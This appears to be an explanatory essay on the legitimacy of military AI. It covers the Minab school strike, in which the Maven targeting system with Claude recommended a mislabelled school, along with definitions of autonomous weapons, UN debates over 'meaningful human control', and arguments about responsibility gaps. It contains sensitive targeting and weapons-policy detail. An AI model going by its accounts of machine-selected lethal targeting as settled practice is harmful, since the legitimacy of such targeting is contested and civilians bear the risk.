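# What makes military AI legitimate: democratic oversight and human control of targeting

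## Two questions about AI in war: who authorises it and who controls each attack

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, plan operations, propose targets and guide weapons. Lawyers, philosophers, officers and legislators disagree about what makes such use legitimate, but two answers recur. One is human control, meaning that a person must control each decision to attack. The other is democratic authorisation and accountability, meaning that elected representatives must consent to the war, the weapon and the rules for its use, and must be able to question, correct and punish those in charge.

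### A strike from budget to impact

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Most of what the public knows about how this happened comes from anonymous accounts by officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

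The chain of decisions starts with Congress, which controls the defence budget. The Pentagon used part of that budget to buy the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform made by the data company Palantir. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) puts the contract at $1.3 billion. Maven merges satellite images, drone feeds, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen, classifies targets and recommends weapons. It also uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike.

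In the last days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. The order left planners little time to finalise their target lists, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Commanders and their superiors also set the conditions under which the planners worked. US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that ran the attack, had to find strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the naval division of Iran's Revolutionary Guard was high on its target list. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the units that check plans for danger to civilians, and Centcom's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were never mandatory, and nobody from Centcom's team looked at the Minab site.

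The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main intelligence database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the database used for targeting. So the site went into Maven under its old label, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take staff hours, but Maven cut much of the work to several minutes.

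Human review followed as part of what the military calls a kill chain, a sequence whose steps have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, though Palantir denies that this is its responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026). By late September the Pentagon had not released its report on the strike, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

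A supporter of human control will focus on the period between Maven's list and the launch, and ask whether the officer who approved the target had enough information to recognise a school, enough time to look, and the power to refuse. A supporter of democratic authorisation will consider a longer period, and ask whether Congress knew what it was paying for and consented to the war, who decided that review for civilian harm could lapse, and whether anyone can hold that person to account. The two concerns overlapped on 12 March, when more than 120 House Democrats used their power to question the executive about human control. Their letter to the Pentagon asked whether Maven had helped to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it.

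### Legal, moral and perceived legitimacy

People use "legitimate" in three senses. An attack is legally legitimate if it complies with the law, and morally legitimate if it is rightful, which a lawful attack may not be. It has perceived legitimacy if people accept it as rightful. Researchers measure this acceptance with surveys and experiments.

NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, during the Kosovo conflict, shows that legality, legitimacy and perceived legitimacy can differ. The UN Security Council had not authorised the campaign, which made it illegal on the usual reading of the UN Charter. An independent international commission reported in 2000 that the campaign was illegal but legitimate, because diplomatic options had run out and the bombing freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression. Most NATO publics accepted the war, while Russians and Chinese widely condemned it.

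Both standards for military AI are claims about moral legitimacy. A poll in which voters approve of a weapon is evidence about its perceived legitimacy, but doesn't settle whether the voters are right. Similarly, a finding that a strike was lawful doesn't settle whether anyone had the standing to order it.

### Going to war and fighting it

The Kosovo campaign also shows why the decision to go to war should be judged separately from how the war is fought. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military supply office. A person can consider the campaign justified but not this attack. Soldiers can also fight scrupulously in a war that their government should never have begun. Human control concerns only how a war is fought, while democratic authorisation covers both questions, since representatives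 can vote on whether to go to war and on the weapons and rules the armed forces use.

Conduct has its own body of law, international humanitarian law or the law of war, which binds both sides no matter who started the fighting. Every attack must satisfy three of its rules:

- Distinction: attackers must at all times tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
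- Proportionality: they must not attack if they expect incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Precautions: they must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, and must choose means and methods that spare civilians as far as feasible.

The Minab strike illustrates all three rules. A working school is a civilian object, so the rule of distinction forbids knowingly aiming at it. If the planners had instead aimed at the Guard's naval installation, fewer than 100 yards away, proportionality would have required them to weigh the deaths they could expect at the school. UN investigators faulted the verification, concluding in September 2026 that the United States had not done everything feasible to check the target, that the failure "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds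 to call the strike a war crime.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further action by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect heat, movement, shape or a radar signal matching a stored "target profile", such as the signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. An autonomous weapon does not need AI. Landmines fit the definition, as do the automatic guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles.

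A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a human decides whether to attack. Maven is one, and *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes two others that Israel uses. Lavender gives individuals a risk score, based on factors such as their phone calls, social media connections and changes of address, and flags the highest scorers for possible attack. Gospel proposes buildings, tunnels and other structures as targets. Israel says that a human operator must approve every strike.

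The category matters because much of the existing regulation covers only autonomous weapons. For example, Congress requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). That requirement would not bring the Minab strike before Congress, because Maven is not a weapon and the missiles went to a site that planners had already chosen.

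The line between the two categories depends on what it means to "select" a target. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that diplomats have debated definitions for years without settling this. In military practice, selection has many stages. Under NATO's procedure, political guidance first limits the kinds of target that planners may consider. Staff then locate and characterise possible targets, test the intelligence, confirm that each is a lawful objective and rank them by priority. Just before the attack, operators must confirm that what they are about to strike is the listed target.

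Humans and machines can divide these tasks in many ways. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, circles over an area looking for enemy radar, compares the signals it detects with a library of known ones and dives when it finds a match. Its designers and operators decided beforehand that hostile radars were lawful targets, built the library and set how close a match must be. The weapon determines which radar it destroys. Sari concludes that selection is only partly automated even here, but that the machine now makes the last check, whether the object is a radar of the right kind. With decision-support software, an officer makes the final choice, but the software may have discarded nearly all the alternatives before the officer sees anything. Wood and colleagues worry that such recommendations let people offload the decision about who lives or dies, even where approval formally remains with them.

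Governments have come closer to a common definition, though it is still awkward to say exactly which weapons it covers. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chaired a UN group of governmental experts, told the committee preparing the Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention that the group had adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. The experts had dropped the word "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December.

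According to a United Nations transcript, the chair read two understandings into the record shortly before the adoption. The first was that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The second was that it also depends on who selected the group of targets. A system still falls within the definition if officers name only a class of objects and the system works out which members to strike, but if they single out a particular enemy formation, they have chosen the target themselves.

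The LRASM, an American anti-ship missile, shows how fine this line is. It can pick out a specific ship from a group, and Wood and colleagues list it among autonomous weapons. But if an officer chose the group, the US directive on autonomy in weapons would class the missile as semi-autonomous, and the chair's reading would seem to leave it outside the UN definition as well. A US Senate bill uses a broader definition by changing a conjunction. It covers weapon systems that can identify, select *or* engage targets without further intervention, so on its face it would include a weapon that only identified targets by itself.

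### In, on and out of the loop

A simpler vocabulary describes the person's role. With a human in the loop, someone must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself and the person can only watch and interrupt it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part after activation. The Congressional Research Service matches these phrases to the categories of the US directive. The category it matches to "in the loop" covers weapons that engage only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, so a guided missile that needs no steering after launch can still have a human in the loop.

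*Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, suggests that the difference between a human being on the loop and out of the loop is one of degree. It gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within an area. The commander can switch the gun off, but it picks its targets and fires faster than a person could follow, and the entry classes it as out of the loop. How much control an off switch gives depends on how much time the commander has to use it.

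Some weapons also change category in flight. Ukrainian firms sell "last mile" modules that let a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut the link to its pilot. If the pilot had already marked a vehicle and the drone only keeps tracking it, a human chose the target, and the ICRC does not count this as autonomy in the relevant sense. If the drone searches for another vehicle, it becomes an autonomous weapon, perhaps within seconds and with the same hardware.

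Minab is at the other end of the scale. By Cooper's account, humans decided what to attack, which would place a human in the loop. That phrase means that someone's approval was necessary, regardless of how much that person knew about the site or how long they had to think about it.

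## What human control of targeting means

In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 proposed "meaningful human control", a more demanding standard than having a human in the loop. Lawyers, diplomats and officers have argued ever since about what "meaningful" adds.

### From a campaign paper to the UN talks

The phrase comes from a paper on British policy towards unmanned weapons. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in international law at the US Naval War College, summarises its three elements for the Modern War Institute. First, those who plan and carry out an attack need adequate information about the target area, the reason for proposing each target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. Second, a human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

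Article 36 applied the phrase both to how weapons are used and to which weapons a state has, as Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, points out in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025). The group asked the British government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks and not to develop systems that could attack without it. Campaigners still want both rules. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (January 2026) criticised a UN draft that included a duty on states to ensure control but no clear prohibition on weapons that inherently lack it.

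By May 2014 "meaningful human control" had become a standard term in the UN talks in Geneva, which are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) attribute the phrase's success partly to its vagueness. Governments and publics can grasp the idea of control without technical knowledge, and states that disagree about autonomous weapons can all endorse it. The phrase also let diplomats set aside the definition of autonomy and ask what people must do. But when Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote, states had agreed only on the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force.

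Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 stated two premises behind the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2016 briefing for the Geneva delegates, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The first premise is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. This describes what people consider legitimate, so it still needs an argument to support it. Wood, for one, defends weapons that operate with nobody in the loop. The second premise is that a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, is not really exercising control.

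The premise about the button extends the standard beyond autonomous weapons to an officer who clicks through a list of targets from a decision-support system. A 2024 draft in the UN negotiations reflected this premise by counting a weapon as autonomous if it needed only "nominal human input" after activation. Article 36 (2024) supported the clause because it closed a loophole, but the December 2025 draft omitted it.

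### The conditions for control

Roff and Moyes treat control as a matter of degree and name four things that increase it:

- Predictable, reliable and transparent technology: the weapon behaves as expected, fails safely, and lets its operator find out why it acts as it does.
- Accurate information: the user knows what the attack should achieve, how the weapon works and what is in the area where it will operate.
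- Timely action and intervention: the user launches the weapon while the information still holds, and a person, a process or another system can step in afterwards.
- Accountability: identifiable people face consequences for what they do or fail to do.

"Timely" has no fixed value here. Roff and Moyes allow anything from picoseconds to days, so an automatic cut-off could count as intervention.

Roff and Moyes apply these conditions to every attack, for a legal reason. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They infer that the drafters expected people to judge each attack separately. So approving a campaign does not amount to controlling each attack in it, and a weapon may not go from one attack to the next without a new human order. Otherwise, they fear, armies could define "attack"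 so broadly that one early judgment covered a wide area and a long time, about which no commander could know enough. They acknowledge that their argument is weakened because the law sets no limit on how far apart, in distance or time, two strikes can be and still form one attack.

The American analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a shorter list in 2015. Under it, operators must make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons, and must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Design, testing and training must together give them effective control over the weapon's use. The list does not separately require a way to stop the weapon after launch. Horowitz and Scharre also warned against a definition so strict that armies have rarely or never met it, because such a definition would do little to show what autonomy changes.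 Gunners and bomber crews, for example, have long released weapons they could not call back.

Trabucco doubts that Article 36's three elements form a distinct standard. She argues that the law of war already requires attackers to gather information, and that accountability comes after the attack, so it has no effect on how the weapon behaves. A positive action by the operator would amount to human control, but it would also remove the advantage of a machine that may choose targets faster and with fewer mistakes.

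Roff and Moyes can reply on accountability that people who expect consequences behave differently beforehand, so a commander who expects an inquiry has a reason to study the map more carefully. They can also argue that the legal duty to gather information applies to an attack, so it protects civilians only if attacks stay small enough for a person to know what they involve. Trabucco's point about positive action is harder to answer, and its strength depends on whether the attack begins when the operator launches the weapon or when the weapon turns towards a target.

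### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define control before asking how much of it a weapon needs. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person controls an action, in the sense that matters for praise and blame, if it comes from a process that is the person's own and that responds to reasons. For example, a driver who would have stopped on noticing a child in the road controls the car in this sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this theory into two conditions for a whole system, meaning the machine together with its operators, interfaces and procedures.

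Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The Lieber Institute quotes a formula in which the system's behaviour must "covary" with a human agent's moral reasons for acting or not acting. One can test this by changing the facts so that there is a good reason to hold fire, and checking whether the system would do so.

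Tracing requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

A weapon could satisfy both conditions without anyone supervising it in flight, and having a human in the loop does not guarantee that a system meets them. The Minab strike seems to have failed the tracking condition, because the analyst's 2019 note was a reason to re-examine the target and the target list did not change in response. It is harder to tell whether the strike met the tracing condition, because that depends on whether any of the people who approved the target understood how old Maven's data could be.

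The tracking condition is difficult to apply because it does not settle which reasons are "relevant". A commander's reason to win quickly may conflict with a lawyer's reason to spare a building, and a system that perfectly tracked a brutal commander's wishes would hardly be under the kind of control campaigners want. The right reasons must therefore come from the law or a moral theory, and the condition then sets out what it takes for a system to respond to them.

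### How targeting spreads control over many people

In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), the Dutch legal scholar Merel Ekelhof describes NATO targeting as a cycle of six phases, which can overlap and repeat, with people exercising control throughout. She argues that the usual picture of one operator and one weapon is out of date. She attended targeting courses and wargames and spoke to more than fifty practitioners.

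Suppose that NATO wants to disable an enemy's truck-mounted radars, which guide anti-aircraft missiles. Before the cycle starts, the North Atlantic Council, where the member states are represented, must decide to intervene and approve broad sets of targets such as air defences. The cycle then runs as follows:

1. The joint force commander turns the political aims into military objectives and limits on collateral damage.
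2. Analysts study the air defences, check that the radars are valid targets and place them on a prioritised list.
3. Specialists match a weapon to each target. Here they might choose a loitering munition, the class of weapon to which the Harpy belongs.
4. The commander approves the plan and assigns forces.
5. A unit plans the mission and carries it out.
6. Analysts assess the results, which feed into the next round.

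By the time the weapon is launched, many people have already made decisions about the target. Ekelhof reports an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of targeting. If so, software in an intelligence office may affect human control more than an advanced sensor in a missile, and she wants the debate to move from autonomous weapons to autonomous targeting. She thinks better software might give commanders a clearer view of the area and so more control, or it might change the relationship between people and machines until the loss of control becomes unacceptable.

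CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, concluded from recent battlefield experience that focusing only on the trigger pull would not protect civilians adequately. It recommended safeguards across targeting, policy and testing.

People can control an autonomous weapon at four main points, the earliest of which is its design. Trabucco imagines a Reaper drone that spots enemy fighters in a vehicle, predicts that they will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and requests permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. Control over this strike also depended on whoever designed the drone to be able to fire without an answer and on the planner who had authorised it to strike in remote areas, though most people would ask whether the operator had control.

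Commanders can also limit the area, the duration, the types of target and the number of strikes. In the September talks transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Norway's delegate called a cap on the number of engagements very practical, because the weapon would then need some kind of reauthorisation to continue. Such limits work even if the weapon loses contact with its operator, but commanders have to set them in advance, based on what they know at that time.

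A person who approves each target later can use newer information, but only if they have the time and knowledge to do so. The last opportunity for human control is to interrupt the weapon. Singapore's delegate observed that air-defence systems may have only seconds to respond, too few for a person to intervene meaningfully. Interruption also requires a working communications link. Zamani notes that the remote control of Russia's Uran-9 combat robot frequently malfunctioned in Syria.

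These partial controls may not add up to control of the attack. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concluded that armies could lawfully use autonomous weapons in many situations if they followed steps like NATO's and if humans decided when and how to employ the weapon. Roff and Moyes also want control before, during and after an attack, but they deny that decisions by senior commanders can make up for a lack of control at the tactical level, where soldiers carry out attacks. The tracing condition suggests a reason, because if a hundred people each control a small part of the process, perhaps none of them understands enough of it to be responsible for the result. Ekelhof's account shows where people can exercise control, but not how much of it one person must have.

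Some military researchers would drop the word "control". In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that it implies micromanaging simple machines. Western armies prefer "mission command", in which a leader states the purpose and the acceptable risk and trusts subordinates to work out the rest. Hepworth and colleagues propose to treat capable machines in a similar way. The analogy is weak on responsibility, because a machine isn't a legal agent that a court can punish for an unlawful attack, as a subordinate is. Roff and Moyes had already objected to the idea that commanders can subordinate a weapon as they would a soldier.

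### Three wordings

"Meaningful human control" is one of three formulas that states have disputed. Its supporters spelled out what it means in submissions to a UN report of July 2024, which the Lieber Institute summarises. They said humans must have enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and be able to exercise the judgment that the law of war requires. Humans must also be able to limit the weapon's tasks and targets and the duration, area and scale of its use, to change its mission, and to interrupt or deactivate it.

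The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version of its directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise such judgment. The Congressional Research Service explains that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. American diplomats told the UN that a focus on control would "obscure rather than clarify" the real challenges. In their view, no single level of judgment suits every context, and a computer may perform some functions better than a person.

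The *Rolling text* of December 2025, a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), uses a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had earlier asked whether the term allowed for people sometimes exercising control indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target.

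The American formula permits the most. A commander could send out a weapon that nobody can recall and that may strike many times, provided that doing so reflected an appropriate level of judgment for the situation. The directive requires the weapon to finish within the time and area the commander intended, or else to stop or ask for further instructions, but it sets no maximum time or area. But the American formula also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which the UN formula leaves out.

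Meaningful human control, as Roff and Moyes define it, forbids a series of attacks on a single order, which the American formula can allow. It also forbids an officer to approve targets without understanding them, even when software only recommends them, a case the UN formula does not cover. But Roff and Moyes's conditions do not restrict the type of target, so a well-informed commander could satisfy them while using an autonomous weapon against people. The December text would have states restrict such weapons to "military objects" inside a defined perimeter.

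The UN formula allows human control to end before the weapon picks its target, which some supporters of meaningful human control would reject. It is also the only one of the three with an explicit safeguard against weapons that significantly change their own mission by learning in the field. Israel's delegate opposed that safeguard in September 2026, arguing that lawful updates can happen within preset limits and that the text should forbid only changes that would violate the law of war.

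By then the chair had proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed this because the original phrase, taken as a single concept, could be read to mean that a person must control the system throughout its operation. Pakistan replied that if "human" described only the judgment, readers might conclude that a machine could control itself.

The grammar mattered because delegations disagreed about what must happen after launch. The chair's draft allowed direct or indirect control "provided they determine" that the attack will comply with the law. Pakistan warned that a state could then fulfil its duty by making this determination in good faith, whatever the weapon did next. Its delegate distinguished care from capacity, since an officer may act with great care and still be unable to make the weapon follow a decision. Norway cited the legal duty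 of constant care, which requires a new assessment when circumstances change. It wanted a person to be able to apply a judgment to the weapon whenever the law calls for one, but did not ask for continuous supervision. The ICRC likewise said that the law does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon itself, but that people must control its effects in the circumstances of each attack.

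The reversed order prevailed. In the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair says the report adopted in September requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict. Another United Nations transcript shows that Turkey stated for the record, just before the adoption, that it did not read these words as a new legal standard or as a demand for constant direct control. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that Washington had sought flexibility on human judgment.

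The adopted text also omits the first of Roff and Moyes's conditions. The experts had removed a requirement of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability by December 2025, then restored a version of it in the July 2026 draft. The final report mentions none of the four, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

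### A one-hour search for radar vehicles

In the example of the truck-mounted radars, an officer launches one loitering munition to search a fixed area for an hour. The officer has recent intelligence that radar trucks are there and that civilians have left. Like the Harpy, the munition dives on the first radar signal that matches its library. If it finds no match within the hour, it destroys itself over empty ground. The munition is an autonomous weapon on the UN chair's reading because the officer chose only a class of targets.

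Whether the officer has meaningful human control depends on when the attack begins. If it begins at launch, the mission can meet Roff and Moyes's conditions, because the officer took a positive action, understood the area and the munition, and made one legal judgment about one limited attack. If it begins when the munition dives, no human started it. Trabucco reads Article 36's element in this stricter way; she says it would stop an autonomous weapon from engaging a target independently.

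The American formula raises fewer problems. A commander who judges it lawful and sensible to let the munition search this area for an hour has exercised judgment over the use of force. The formula doesn't require anyone to see the vehicle before the munition hits it.

The mission can satisfy all five measures listed in the December 2025 text. A human within a responsible chain of command assesses the legal obligations. Limits on target type, duration, area and number of strikes let the officer anticipate the effects. The munition cannot change its own mission, can destroy itself, and attacks only military objects within a perimeter.

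All three questions are easier to answer for some types of target. A military radar is a military objective by nature, whereas a civilian bus carrying soldiers is one only by use and may be carrying civilians again by the time of the strike. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) therefore proposed restricting autonomous weapons to objectives by nature, a rule that earlier drafts had contained but the July 2026 draft omitted. Even under that rule, a radar truck may park beside a house, and a munition that senses only radar signals will not detect the house, so the officer has to know the area well enough to account for that risk.

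Small changes to the mission separate the formulas. The answers below are readings of the wording, and some states would dispute them.

| Change to the mission | Meaningful human control | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Context-appropriate judgement and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can recall the munition | Unclear: the 2024 list includes a power to interrupt, but Roff and Moyes might accept an automatic cut-off | Yes, if the commander's judgment was appropriate | Yes, if the munition can deactivate or destroy itself |
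| The launching officer knows only the coordinates, and a distant headquarters judged the mission lawful | No: control must exist at the tactical level | Yes, if headquarters judged with appropriate care | Probably: a human in the chain of command made the legal assessment |
| One order covers a week of launches against any radar in the region | No: each attack needs its own order | Yes, if the commander intended that time and area | Unclear: the text calls for limits but gives no figures |
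| The munition adds new signals to its library in flight | Doubtful: its behaviour becomes harder to predict | The phrase alone does not forbid it | No, if this significantly changes the mission without human intervention |

Amoroso and Tamburrini would also be stricter about the original mission. They want a person to be able to prevent a malfunction from becoming a disaster, to bear responsibility for the attack, and to make the moral decision to use force. Because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave in war, Amoroso and Tamburrini would by default require a high level of human control over selecting and engaging targets. States could make exceptions only by international agreement, for particular weapons and uses. They regard defences against incoming projectiles, such as Israel's Iron Dome, as less problematic. They worry about the Harpy NG, a version of the Harpy that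 can search for up to nine hours after launch, because civilians may enter the area in that time and the weapon has little ability to identify what it detects. A one-hour search reduces that danger, but under their proposal it would still need an agreed exception.

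## Why human control is said to make an attack legitimate

The purpose of human control determines whether the officer in the radar example needs more of it than one order and a one-hour limit. Supporters of human control mostly give three reasons for it: someone must be answerable for each death, a human should consider a life before ending it, and the law of war requires judgments that nobody can program into a machine in advance. These reasons support different amounts of control, and a weapon can satisfy one but fail another.

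### Someone to hold responsible

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined a robot aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned and nobody gave a confused order. The aircraft had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, but they do not justify the killing. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge. Sparrow asks who should face it here, and argues as follows:

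1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. Unless they were negligent, the programmers of a truly autonomous weapon are not responsible, because it can learn and choose in ways they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander who sends it into battle is not responsible, because orders influence what it attacks but do not determine it.
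4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
5. There are no other plausible candidates.
6. So it is wrong to fight with such weapons.

Sparrow defends the opening premise as the least we owe an enemy. If nobody answers for their deaths, we treat the people we kill like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Without someone to prosecute, the law of war would also deter nobody. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which no one is to blame, and objects only to weapons that routinely cause such deaths. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for the adults who send them to control them, but are too young to be blamed.

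The argument covers fewer weapons than the title *Killer Robots* suggests. Sparrow compares a merely unpredictable weapon to long-range artillery. Gunners know that some shells will land off target, and the officer who orders them to fire is responsible for those shells too. In 2007 he considered all existing autonomous weapons merely unpredictable, so his argument would not apply to a munition that dives on any matching radar signal. He also thought that having a human approve each strike would avoid the problem for a while, but he expected faster combat and vulnerable radio links to lead to people being removed from the decision.

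In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller dispute the comparison with children. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries, and Simpson and Müller have no doubt that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings that followed. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who is not quite competent to do it, as when a car owner hands a learner the keys and stays at home. By the same reasoning, whoever deploys a nearly autonomous weapon is responsible for its unjust killings.

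They accept that some deaths would leave nobody to *blame*, and they illustrate this with a bridge. An engineer must build it to a required standard of reliability, an inspector must check it, and drivers must respect the weight limit. If a seven-ton truck brings down a bridge rated for five tons, the driver is at fault. If a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, and the standard did not require it to survive such a flood, perhaps nobody is. With weapons, public authorities would set the standard, engineers would build to it, and commanders would stay within the permitted uses. Suppose the standard allows one civilian death for every hundred combatants attacked. If everyone has done their part and the weapon kills that one civilian, nobody is to blame.

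Simpson and Müller therefore replace Sparrow's opening premise with a test of fairness. The difficulty they face is that robots protect the attacker's soldiers while exposing foreign civilians to a danger they never agreed to. To show when such a shift is unfair, they compare ways of reducing a risk of death in a population of 20 million, partly borrowing from the philosopher James Lenman:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
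|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Sacrifice a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |

Sacrificing a minority saves more lives than reducing everyone's risk equally, but it is objectionable because a million people face five times their original risk for the sake of others. The unequal reduction makes everyone safer, even if some gain more. Simpson and Müller think using robots can resemble the unequal reduction. Let *r*₁ be an enemy civilian's risk of unjust death when an all-human force fights, and *r*₂ the risk when the force includes robots. The weapons pass if *r*₂ is lower than *r*₁ and as low as is technologically feasible.

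This answers the complaint about unfair risk, but it gives the relatives in Sparrow's argument no one to hold to account. It also moves much of the responsibility from the officer at the screen to the state. Simpson and Müller say that public authorities who fail to regulate such weapons are to blame for the resulting deaths. No one can judge a weapon from one mistake, just as one patient's hallucinations do not show that a malaria drug is unsafe. Somebody has to collect figures from many attacks, so the fairness test depends more on an effective regulator than on a person at each strike.

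Another reply is that limits set before launch keep a human responsible for whatever follows. Wood (2026) describes an anti-tank weapon that recognises targets by radar, engine noise and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A careful officer can keep it away from farms and building sites, launch it at night when farmers are at home, or require a match from another sensor before it strikes. If it destroys a bulldozer anyway, the officer is responsible, having known of that risk and accepted it. Wood compares this to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians may be inside.

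Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He argues that only the policy loop needs a human. If control had to last until impact, anti-tank mines, fire-and-forget missiles and long-range artillery would all be suspect. He adds that Roff and Moyes's demand for control over each attack would rule out many missile defences already in use.

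Wood's argument depends on conditions that bring him close to Sparrow's position. The users must be competent and act in good faith, the limits on area and time must be narrow, and the weapon must not learn in the field. Wood shows that armies can do a great deal with autonomous weapons before they reach Sparrow's case, in which a weapon bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own. But he does not show who would be responsible in that case, because a weapon that met his conditions would not act that way.

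Wood also says that a person who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is exercising it criminally. In this minimal sense, control helps identify whom to blame but does not show that the attack was right. He worries about people offloading decisions mainly when they use decision-support systems, because the user of an autonomous weapon at least has to think through the engagement in advance.

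Some philosophers would assign responsibility by rank or by agreement. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to share it. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that an office-holder could accept responsibility beforehand for whatever the machine does, in exchange for the prestige of the post. The office-holder's consent eases Sparrow's worry that blaming commanders is unfair to them. But if relatives want to know why someone died, the office-holder may know no more than they do.

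### When no one has committed a crime

The gap is easier to show in criminal law, because war crimes require a guilty state of mind. Crootof (2016) explains in *War Torts* that the accused must have acted wilfully, which courts usually take to mean intentionally or recklessly. A programmer who designs a weapon to massacre villagers meets this standard, and so does a commander who recklessly sends a weapon into a city when it cannot tell civilians from soldiers. But suppose a naval weapon passes its tests, patrols where it should and sinks a cruise ship it has classified as a warship. If nobody intended this or acted recklessly, no one is guilty of a war crime.

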